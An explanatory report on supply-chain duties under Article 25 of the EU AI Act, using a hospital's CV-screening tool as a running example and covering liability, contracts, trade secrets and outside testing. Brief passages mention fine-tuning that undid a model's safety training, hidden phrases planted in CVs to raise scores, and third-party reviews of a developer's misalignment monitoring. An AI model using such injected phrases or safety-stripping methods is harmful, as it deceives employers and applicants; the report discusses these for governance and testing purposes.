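Summaries of the amendments can make existing requirements look new. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note on what has changed, describes the initial provider's duty to cooperate and the written agreements with suppliers without distinguishing them from the new provisions, although both were already in the 2024 text.

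### Rebranding, modifying and repurposing

A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market, even if it doesn't modify the system. The rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. It is unclear whether such a contract can make the original company answerable to regulators again, or only settles which company does the work and pays for it.

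A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the company does not have to repeat tests of anything the modification did not affect.

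Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the original assessment covered none of this, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify:

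- The retailer uses the same tool, unchanged, for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the tool each year on recent applications, which slightly shifts the results for some groups.
- It changes the scoring weights in a settings menu that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that is noticeably more or less accurate.

Whether a customer becomes a provider often depends on how broadly the vendor wrote its original assessment. Assessing the tool for all jobs and a range of settings takes more testing at the start, but makes customers less likely to become providers by accident. A vendor that assessed it only for shop assistants saved money and left its customers with more of the legal risk.

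Small updates that each count as routine can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, could require periodic checks for this. The extra work seems worthwhile for tools that change every few weeks.

A harder problem arises when one system's output feeds another. In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a separate alarm on the ward uses that estimate to set its sensitivity. The maker of the risk software recalibrates it, as planned in its assessment, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different from those the alarm's maker used in testing, so the alarm may perform worse and patients may be less safe, even though neither company has made a substantial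 modification.

The third way to become a provider is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose assistant clearly does this. It is less clear whether an employer does it when its recruiters ask an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees but still rank the candidates themselves. Counting this use would soon make many employers providers without their noticing, while excluding it would let an employer do much of its screening with a chatbot that nobody has assessed for hiring.

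According to Schnurr, the company that takes over as provider does not appear to have any duty to tell the original provider. A software firm may therefore not know that a customer has modified its tool until the customer asks for help or something goes wrong.

### What the initial provider still owes

Once another company has become the provider, the initial provider no longer has that role for that particular system. However, it must cooperate closely with its successor. The 2026 text requires it, where relevant, to:

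- make available enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance
- disclose known limitations and failure modes
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the CV tool, this would mean telling the new provider that the test CVs came from office workers, and letting the provider run nurses' CVs through the tool before launch. This information and access are among the most useful things a supplier can offer, but the 2024 text left companies to argue over whether "necessary information" included them.

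The duty covers only "known" failures, so a firm that never tested for a problem has nothing to disclose except, arguably, that it did not test. Paragraph 2 does not help ordinary customers, because it applies only after a different firm has become the provider. Employers that only use the tool have to rely on other parts of the Act, such as the duty to supply instructions for use.

The initial provider does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. This exemption matters to companies that sell general-purpose assistants. It does not help the maker of a CV tool, because the tool was high-risk from the start.

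Paragraph 3 covers AI used as a safety component in a product subject to EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device. The product's manufacturer is the provider if the AI is sold or put into use under the manufacturer's name. In 2026 the European Union moved machinery out of this regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection. It can then limit several of the AI Act's duties for those products, including those in Article 25.

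### Written agreements with suppliers

Paragraph 4 matters more for most AI products, because it applies even if the provider never changes. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party whose AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes go into that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

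The amendment adds "AI model" to this list, though the 2024 text almost certainly covered models already. That text exempted free and open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", an exception that would have been unnecessary if the rule didn't cover models. Before the amendment, a model developer could still have argued that the rule didn't apply to models. "Services" should cover the cloud host too, although CERRE (2025) describes cloud and model platforms as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates".

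Article 25(4) requires suppliers to sign a written agreement with every provider of a high-risk system that uses their component. The open-source exemption covers a volunteer who publishes a PDF reader, but not someone who publishes a general-purpose model. This fits badly with the rest of the Act, since Article 53 frees the developers of many open models from the duty to supply documentation to companies that build on them. A developer whose model anyone can download may not know which providers use it. Standard terms in the licence might satisfy the rule, but nothing in the text confirms this.

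Paragraph 4 binds both parties, so if a large model developer ignores a small firm's request for an agreement, both are in breach. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would give the firm a draft to propose.

Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets and other confidential information, but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 involves no exchange of information, so the reference to it looks like a drafting mistake that the amendments didn't correct. Schnurr points out that the Act's preamble does extend the protection to suppliers under paragraph 4.

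### Fines and starting dates

In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duties to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Both changes were kept in the negotiations with member states. The final Regulation adds "obligations of providers and operators pursuant to Article 25(2) and (4)" to the breaches listed in Article 99(4). Previously, any penalty for refusing to help would have depended on national law.

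The maximum fine for breaches on this list is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, and the 2026 amendments extend this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A software firm with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000, and a model developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million.

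The new entry may not cover every supplier. Model developers count as "providers" under the Act, but its definition of an "operator" seems to leave out companies that supply only data, hosting or ordinary software. A data vendor has to sign a written agreement under paragraph 4, but the new entry might not give an authority the power to fine it for refusing.

Article 25 applies from 2 December 2027 to AI systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company can keep selling the same version after the relevant date if the first copy was on the market in time.

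The reach of this exception depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers often retire a rented model within a year or two of its release, so the maker of a CV tool will soon have to replace its model. If replacing the model is a significant change, few such tools will stay exempt beyond 2029. If it isn't, a firm could launch its tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

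### The employer puts its own name on the CV tool

Suppose a hospital presents the tool to applicants under its own name. Under paragraph 1, the hospital becomes the provider. It has to manage the risks, make sure that someone has tested the tool properly, carry out a conformity assessment and report serious incidents. The software firm has to hand over its documentation, disclose the failures it knows about and let the hospital run tests.

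This puts the heaviest duties on the hospital, which knows least about how the tool works and has too few applicants to test it well. The rule makes practical sense because applicants and regulators can find the company whose name is on the system, and a company that wants credit for a product should be prepared to answer for it. But the hospital gains almost nothing by taking on these duties. It would do better to leave the firm's name on the tool, or to agree in the contract that the firm will do the provider's work.

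### The software firm fine-tunes the model

In this variant, the firm fine-tunes the rented model on past hiring decisions. It remains the provider of the tool. If it fine-tunes the model before launch, it assesses the tool with the fine-tuned model in place. If it does so after launch, it needs a new assessment unless it planned for the change in the original one.

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of the *model*, and so have to document it under Article 53. Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

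The firm will not come close. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model trains on. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the firm goes through 10,000 applications three times, at 2,000 tokens each. *D* is then 60 million, and *C* is about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A third of 10²⁵ is more than 90,000 times as much.

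A high threshold makes sense for paperwork, because the firm can't describe how the developer trained the original model, and even a company above the threshold has to document only its own changes. However, computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. In the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough to undo the safety training. This leaves no gap for the CV tool, because the firm has to test the finished tool anyway. But a company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result to others as a model can change its behaviour a great deal without becoming its provider. The original developer's documents then don't describe the model that the company's customers are using.

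### The model developer's terms forbid hiring

If the developer's terms of use prohibit use in recruitment and the software firm builds its tool on the model anyway, the firm is the provider and has all the usual duties. It has also breached its contract, and the developer can end its access to the model. Whether the developer owes the firm any help depends on what the developer supplied.

If the firm built on a general-purpose *system*, such as a chat assistant with its own interface and safeguards, it has given that system a high-risk purpose and paragraph 2 applies. The developer owes nothing under that paragraph because it has clearly ruled out this use. If the firm built directly on a *model*, paragraph 2 does not apply, because it covers only AI systems. The firm must then rely on paragraph 4, which contains no exemption for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use.

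The Act could therefore be read as requiring the developer to sign an agreement to support a use that its own terms forbid. Schnurr notes that even a supplier exempt under paragraph 2 might owe help under paragraph 4, if its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. The meaning of "clearly specified" is also unsettled. Mentioning the restriction on page 30 of the terms might be enough, or the developer might have to put it somewhere prominent or back it with technical measures, such as a filter that blocks requests to score CVs.

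### Whether suppliers can opt out too easily

If a sentence in the terms of use is enough to exempt a developer from helping, it can write "not for hiring" and keep selling to firms that make hiring tools. Those firms would lose the help they need to test their products properly, at no loss to the developer. The Act's preamble gives some support to critics of such an easy exemption. According to DATUREX's *Recital 85*, a copy of the 2024 text, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation".

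The case for an opt-out starts with how broadly paragraph 4 could apply without one. Schnurr considers an AI agent that calls a search engine while it works. The agent connects only for the moment of the search, and the search company doesn't know that a high-risk system is using its results. The exemption for open-source components doesn't apply, because the search engine is free to use but not open-source. Read literally, paragraph 4 would require a written agreement between the search company and the maker of every such agent in a high-risk field. The same would be true for maps, translation services and weather forecasts. Suppliers might respond by refusing to serve hospitals and employers.

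Schnurr proposes two limits. A supplier would have duties under paragraph 4 only if it had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and it could rule out such uses in its terms. But its declaration would not count if it had a contract for the system and had marketed its product for high-risk uses, or had known about the use and accepted it. He wants to prevent suppliers from escaping through "superficial declarations". (Large suppliers, including some of CERRE's members, would benefit from these limits.)

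The direct-contract rule works well for the search engine, but it would also exempt a model developer whose customers all come through a cloud host. The host would then have to obtain the developer's information and pass it on, a step that Schnurr admits paragraph 4 largely does not address. The knowledge test also creates a problem by giving developers a reason not to ask their customers what they do.

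A simple addition would reduce that problem. When a customer tells a developer that it is building a hiring tool, the developer would have to either provide the help or stop supplying the model for that purpose. The search company would not have to do anything until somebody wrote to it. Some firms would hide their use for fear of losing the model, but they would then have a weak claim to the developer's help.

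The fear that high-risk rules will spread to all software also depends on how much each supplier would have to do. Schnurr argues that suppliers should have to answer a request only if the provider needs the information for a specific duty, and that their duties should increase with their component's effect on the system's risk. The company that makes the tool's charts could then answer in a paragraph, while the model developer would have to do much more. These limits would make the opt-out less important to small suppliers and weaken the case for offering it to large ones.

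*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act allocates duties, builds on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Banning the use of a model for hiring in the terms of use changes none of these by itself. The developer can still foresee that some customers will ignore the ban, and it still earns money from them. Enforcing the ban reduces both the risk and the developer's income from the banned use. Opting out of duties through such a ban is therefore easiest to defend when the developer enforces it.

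### Who enforces the rules

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that the Office asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models.

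That channel could be valuable to the maker of the CV tool. If a developer doesn't supply the documentation Article 53 requires, the firm can now report the developer to its supervising authority, which costs much less than suing. The firm will have to wait until December 2027 for help under Article 25.

The AI Office also supervises AI systems, but only if the same company or group made both the system and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A hiring tool that a model developer built on its own model would normally come under the AI Office, while the same kind of tool from a firm that pays to use an outside developer's model comes under a national authority, which may have far fewer specialists.

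For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect offices, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data and documents. Such an order could save evidence that would otherwise be lost when a developer replaces a model. To make a company cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The detailed procedure is not yet final, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft of it.

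Guidelines from the Commission could resolve much of the uncertainty about Article 25. The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes one set on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modification. In June 2026 Schnurr described both as still in development. The Regulation sets deadlines in 2027 for guidance on product law and on monitoring after release, but none for guidance on Article 25.

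The Commission's record suggests that the guidelines won't come early. On 19 May 2026, after various delays, it released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Firms that want written agreements in place by December 2027 will probably have to start negotiating before they know exactly what the agreements must contain.

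### Liability for defective components

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives injured people no compensation. Compensation falls under the Product Liability Directive, which the EU revised in 2024. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

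The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Suppose a company uses a rented model to build an alarm that sounds when a patient deteriorates. A new version of the model misreads a common medical abbreviation, the alarm doesn't sound, and a patient suffers lasting injury. The patient can claim the full amount from either the alarm company or the model developer, and the two can settle their shares afterwards. If the alarm company has only €300,000, the developer may have to pay the rest. The developer therefore has a reason to care about failures that cause more damage than a small customer could pay for.

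The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the alarm or in the alarm company's instructions. For example, the developer would not be liable if the alarm company's code had cut off half the patient's notes before the model received them. Each company therefore has good reason to record what it supplied, which version it supplied and what it told the other company about it.

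Two rules protect smaller suppliers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds such software into its product is itself liable for the defects. A manufacturer can also agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small company that supplied a software component. Neither rule reduces what the injured person can claim from the manufacturer.

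The directive offers very little to a nurse whom the CV tool wrongly rejects. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a lost job opportunity. She would normally have to bring a discrimination claim against the hospital, which may not know the model's name or the reason for her score. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

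## How information travels by contract and how secrets are protected

A hospital that has to defend its CV-screening tool against a discrimination claim may need facts from companies it has never dealt with. The software firm that built the tool has a similar problem, because it rents its model through a cloud host and has no contract with the model's developer. From December 2027, Article 25 of the AI Act will require the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on what help the suppliers will give. The Act does not settle how information from a supplier's supplier should reach the firm.

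### Asking every supplier, or only the nearest one

Schnurr compares two routes. In the bilateral route, the firm deals with every supplier directly, so it questions the host and the developer separately. In the chain route, each company asks only its own supplier, so the firm asks the host and the host asks the developer.

Read literally, Article 25(4) favours the bilateral route, since it mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. Schnurr recommends the chain anyway, mainly because a provider can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. He finds some support in the Act's preamble, which refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system" and so may cover only those the provider added itself.

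The chain also needs far fewer agreements. Suppose 100 firms each use models from five developers through one host. The bilateral route takes 500 agreements with developers and 100 with the host, while the chain takes 105 in total. When the host adds a sixth developer, it signs one more contract and the firms don't need to sign any. Companies in the chain also have a reason to answer each other's questions, because they already do business together. A host that doesn't answer may lose a customer, while a developer loses little by ignoring a firm that isn't its customer.

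But a chain fails if any company in it doesn't pass on the question or the answer. If the hospital asks something that only the developer knows, the firm and the host must each forward the question, the developer must answer, and the host and the firm must each send the answer back. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the hospital gets its answer 59% of the time. That is poor, but still better than writing to the developer directly if developers answer only half the letters they get from strangers.

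Schnurr accepts that the upper part of the chain depends on "back-to-back" contracts, in which each company obtains from its supplier whatever it has promised its customer. Secrecy is also a problem, because some hosts, including Google and Amazon, sell their own models, and a developer may be reluctant to send a list of its model's weaknesses through a competitor.

### One question about resilience, by both routes

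In this hypothetical case, hundreds of nurses apply on the last day for applications, and several good ones get low scores. The firm wants to know whether heavy use affects the scoring.

The host knows that it shortens long texts when its servers are busy, and the developer knows that the model will score a shortened text without mentioning that the end is missing. Neither fact sounds alarming on its own, but together they explain why a nurse whose registration number is on the last page of a long CV gets the same score as an unregistered nurse.

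Under the bilateral route, the firm writes to both companies, and the host replies within days. The developer first asks which host and settings the firm uses, but the firm doesn't know all the settings. If the developer answers anyway, the firm has both facts in their original wording and knows enough about nurses' CVs to see the problem. If the developer tells the firm to ask its host, the firm has only the host's half of the explanation.

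With the chain route, the firm sends one question to the host, which knows the settings and can ask the developer a better question than the firm could. But the host then holds both facts and doesn't know where nurses put their registration numbers. If someone in its support team summarizes the developer's answer as "the model tolerates shortened inputs", the firm will probably look for the fault elsewhere.

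The host could prevent most of this loss by forwarding the developer's answer unedited, with the date and the model version. The firm also needs another route if the host doesn't reply. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, the firm can ask it directly through the code's 14-day request procedure. So the chain seems the better route for routine questions, with a direct request as the fallback. Schnurr also wants agreements to specify what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide something.

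### A web service with no contract at all

Both routes assume that a contract exists. Suppose the firm turns its tool into an agent that looks up foreign nursing schools on a free accreditation website while it scores each CV. The website's owner, who has never heard of the tool, changes the layout. The agent then gets an empty page and concludes that the school has no accreditation.

Schnurr would exempt such a website from Article 25(4), as he would a search engine. If lawmakers accept that, the responsibility has to stay with the firm, which chose to let its agent use the open web. The firm can limit the agent to approved sites and save a copy of every page that affected a score. It can also test the agent on empty and false pages, and make it refer failed lookups to a recruiter. For a source that determines whether someone counts as qualified, the firm would do better to use an official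 register, or pay for a service whose owner agrees to announce changes.

### When to volunteer information and when to ask for it

A supplier should volunteer information that its customers would not know to ask for, such as notice of an update or a newly discovered weakness. Schnurr, following an earlier proposal by Allison and colleagues, calls this "push". Customers should request information ("pull") when only they know what they need, for example during an investigation.

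Volunteering information requires the supplier to keep a working contact for every customer, which a developer that sells through hosts may not have. Answering requests is expensive for a supplier with thousands of customers, and Schnurr worries that many speculative questions would delay answers to legitimate ones. He suggests that guidance could set out when a supplier may ask a firm to justify its request. He thinks a supplier must at least hand over any information that is relevant to compliance and that the firm can't reasonably find out for itself.

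He also matches the channel to the sensitivity of the information, with publication for general facts, private exchange for sensitive or specific ones, and a regulator or trusted third party for the most sensitive. The table applies this approach to the CV tool.

| Information | Who should start | Suitable channel |
|---|---|---|
| Date on which a model version shuts down | Supplier | Publication, with an alert to customers |
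| Change in the format of answers | Supplier | Publication, with the version number |
| Test results on foreign nursing diplomas | Software firm | Private exchange |
| Logs for one rejected applicant | Software firm | Private exchange, with safeguards for personal data |
| Hidden phrase that raises any CV's score | Supplier | Private warning to customers; exact wording only to a third party |
| Where the training data came from | Software firm | Third party, which reports a conclusion |

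Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for the third-party channel, because under it the supplier owes its duty to the provider. Schnurr thinks the companies can arrange third-party checks by contract, since the assurance still reaches the provider. Sending information to a regulator instead of the provider would change who is entitled to it, and he says guidance would have to allow for this. This arrangement would help the provider only if the regulator passed on enough information to guide the provider's tests.

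### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can still meet all three conditions after its holder shares it with a customer under a confidentiality agreement. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason for a developer not to publish information, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a customer who needs it.

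The maker of the CV tool can comply with the law without seeing the model's source code or weights. But it may be harder to do without performance figures. Schnurr notes that suppliers may consider these sensitive because competitors could use them, although the provider may need them to show that its system is accurate and robust. Often the supplier can share the useful information without revealing its secrets. For example, the maker of the CV tool needs to know how often the model misreads foreign diplomas and under what conditions, but it doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

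The directive also treats studying and testing a product as a lawful way to discover its secrets, unless a contract forbids it, as many software contracts do. Some ban customers from publishing test results, a practice that goes back to the 1980s, when Oracle objected to a benchmark of its database by the computer scientist David DeWitt. A ban on attacking the service is a worse problem for the CV tool, because planting hidden instructions in sample CVs is a sensible security test but also an attack on somebody else's model. The firm should get written permission before it starts.

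### What a public hospital can put in its contract

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are terms that a public body can attach to its contract with a supplier. They are a working document, not the Commission's official position. A hospital that used them would get much more from the software firm than the AI Act gives an ordinary deployer.

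The firm would have to test the tool against thresholds set in advance, and test it again at the hospital if the hospital asked. It would have to hand over its test reports and its accuracy figures for particular groups of people. Once a year, or after a substantial modification, the hospital could audit the firm, interview its staff, visit its offices and publish the conclusions. The hospital would pay for the auditor and reimburse the firm's reasonable costs, but it would not have to reimburse the firm if the audit found a breach.

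These are strong rights, but they apply only to the company that signs.

| Clause | What the firm can do alone | What it needs from the host or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool at the hospital | Run the tests | A model that stays the same afterwards |
| Describe outside models and the contracts for them | Name the model and the host | Permission, if those contracts are confidential |
| Ensure that training data are suitable and representative | Vouch for the CVs it collected | The developer's records |
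| Keep logs and hand them over at the end | Supply its own logs | Their logs, which the clause does not cover |
| Cooperate with an audit | Open its own offices | Access to theirs, which the clauses do not provide |
| Fix defects by a deadline | Change its code and instructions | A corrected model |

The difficulty is clearest in the clause on data, which, according to a drafting note, assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets. A firm that rents a general-purpose model has no such access, so it would be promising something it can't check. The hospital could sue over the broken promise, but it still wouldn't know what was in the data.

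The clauses leave any limit on liability to the main contract, but they require the supplier to cover claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". It is unclear whether that phrase includes a nurse's discrimination claim, so a hospital that wants such claims covered should state this explicitly in the contract.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update to the clauses "really minor" and says the official commentary gives little help with fitting them into a full contract. The IAPP opinion piece *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* is more enthusiastic and describes the clauses as fast becoming a standard for private contracts too. The European Commission offers a lighter version for lower-risk uses, according to its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

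### What a small buyer can get

A hospital that invites bids for a contract can require bidders to accept its terms. The software firm that wins the contract has no such power over its host. It probably signed up online and accepted the host's standard terms, so it can end up promising the hospital an audit, a deadline for repairs and good data when its own suppliers have promised it none of these.

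Limits on liability make this worse. Software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay at about a year's fees. If the firm pays its host £20,000 a year and a fault in the service costs the firm £500,000, it can recover only about 4% of the loss under such a cap. The host then has little financial reason to prevent faults that hurt its customers more than itself.

A small firm can usually get whatever the developer publishes, along with update notices and standard terms on data protection. If the developer signed the code of practice, the firm can also ask for more. It probably can't get a higher liability cap, an inspection of the developer's offices or a promise to keep an old model running. Schnurr expects market pressure to help somewhat, because providers of high-risk systems will prefer suppliers that support their compliance. But he warns that unequal power can prevent agreement, and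 that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help because neither side would have to write its own. Schnurr proposes that the model terms list a suitable channel for each kind of information.

Small buyers could share audits as well as tests. If 100 firms each audited the same host once a year, and each audit took two days of the host's time, the host would lose 200 working days a year and would refuse. Cloud companies avoid this problem in security by paying an outside auditor for one report, often a SOC 2 report, that customers can read in confidence. A similar report on how a model behaves under heavy load or after an update would be useful to every firm in the group.

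### Letting an outsider see the secrets

Customers who rely on a shared audit have to trust a judgment without seeing the evidence behind it. The clearest recent test of this arrangement involves much larger dangers than those posed by a hiring tool. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a report on the risks of its models and removed some passages from the public version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then reviewed the internal version.

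Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, rather than that the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the outside review gave readers information that the public version lacked.

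The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. But readers could rely on this only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto. If it had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have known about it.

Later arrangements gave METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed five days later, on 5 November, and drew on extensive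 non-public data from Anthropic. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

A contract between a developer and an auditor of hiring tools could easily include the same right to disclose redactions. Readers still can't check the reasoning, though, and this has already caused a dispute. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a related METR report, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing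 information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), answered in a reply with the same title that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne has the stronger argument unless Anthropic doubts that the committee can keep the material confidential.

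The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). An auditor can verify a claim only if there is a settled way to test it, and Cotra argues that there is none yet for the risk of losing control of AI. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers can't examine the evidence and work out better standards. This objection is weaker for the CV tool. The claim that "the model misread fewer than 2% of 3,000 foreign diplomas" is narrow, and an auditor can check it by rerunning the test and looking at the CVs.

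Confidential review also depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Small customers that rely on such reviews have no say in whether they happen.

### Protecting people who test without an invitation

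Some testers have no contract with anyone. A journalist, for example, might send pairs of CVs through a hospital's website to see whether the tool marks down foreign nurses. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls on developers to run broad programmes for reporting flaws and to give good-faith testers a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue testers who follow the company's rules. Without one, a tester may break the terms of use just by looking for a flaw, and some will decide not to take the risk.

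Companies have reasons to hesitate before allowing outside testing. From the outside, a researcher's attack looks the same as a criminal's, and a criminal who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. Testers may also publish a working attack before the developer has a fix. The usual answer is to attach conditions, such as leaving other people's data alone and giving the company time to fix the flaw before publication. These conditions let a company judge testers by what they did rather than by who they say they are. The company would still have to read many poor reports.

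A software firm's promise of safe harbour doesn't bind others in the supply chain, such as the host, which could still close the tester's account, or the developer, whose terms the tester may also have broken. No company can give permission to break criminal law. This matters for tests that might produce sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess whatever the tester's purpose.

Testers who do come forward have trouble finding the right place to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and one gave guidance on images of child abuse. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and the developers' own channels accepted reports only about their own systems.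 Someone who finds a hidden phrase that works on several companies' models may therefore have to report it several times.

The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then built a form that can send one report to several organisations. The developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and the product or service through which the tester reached it, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. The journalist testing the hospital's tool may not know even the name. The software firm knows these details, so it would have to add them before passing the report to its host.

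## How regulators in finance, health, the UK and the US divide the duties

Banks use models to detect fraud, price loans and decide who gets one, and they buy many of these models from vendors. Since 2011, years before anyone could rent a language model, American bank regulators have expected a bank to answer for a vendor's model much as it would for its own. Regulators in other fields have required vendors to disclose information, inspected vendors directly, or relied on laws that don't mention AI.

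### Banks that buy their models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on banks' use of models. They told banks to check vendors' models as well as their own, and to ask each vendor for test results and evidence of how it developed the product.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the responsibility with the bank. Under the guidance, the bank should have a vendor's model validated by its own staff or an outsider, even though the vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods. Validation means understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and then comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

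A bank can make that comparison without the vendor's help. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that a fraction *p* = 2% of *n* = 5,000 borrowers will default. If borrowers default independently of each other, the bank should expect

*np* = 100 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 10.

If 160 borrowers default, that is six standard deviations above the expected number, and chance is a very poor explanation. A recession might be a better one, because it hits many borrowers at once, so the bank would want to know how other lenders did before blaming the model.

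This works because the bank can see whether borrowers repay their loans. It can't see whether the applicants the model turned down would have repaid, just as a hospital can't see how the nurses it never hired would have performed.

If the vendor refuses to answer questions, the bank can test the model from outside, limit what it uses the model for, or buy another. The guidance puts no duty on the vendor and no firm duty on the bank. Ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that stem from badly managed models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

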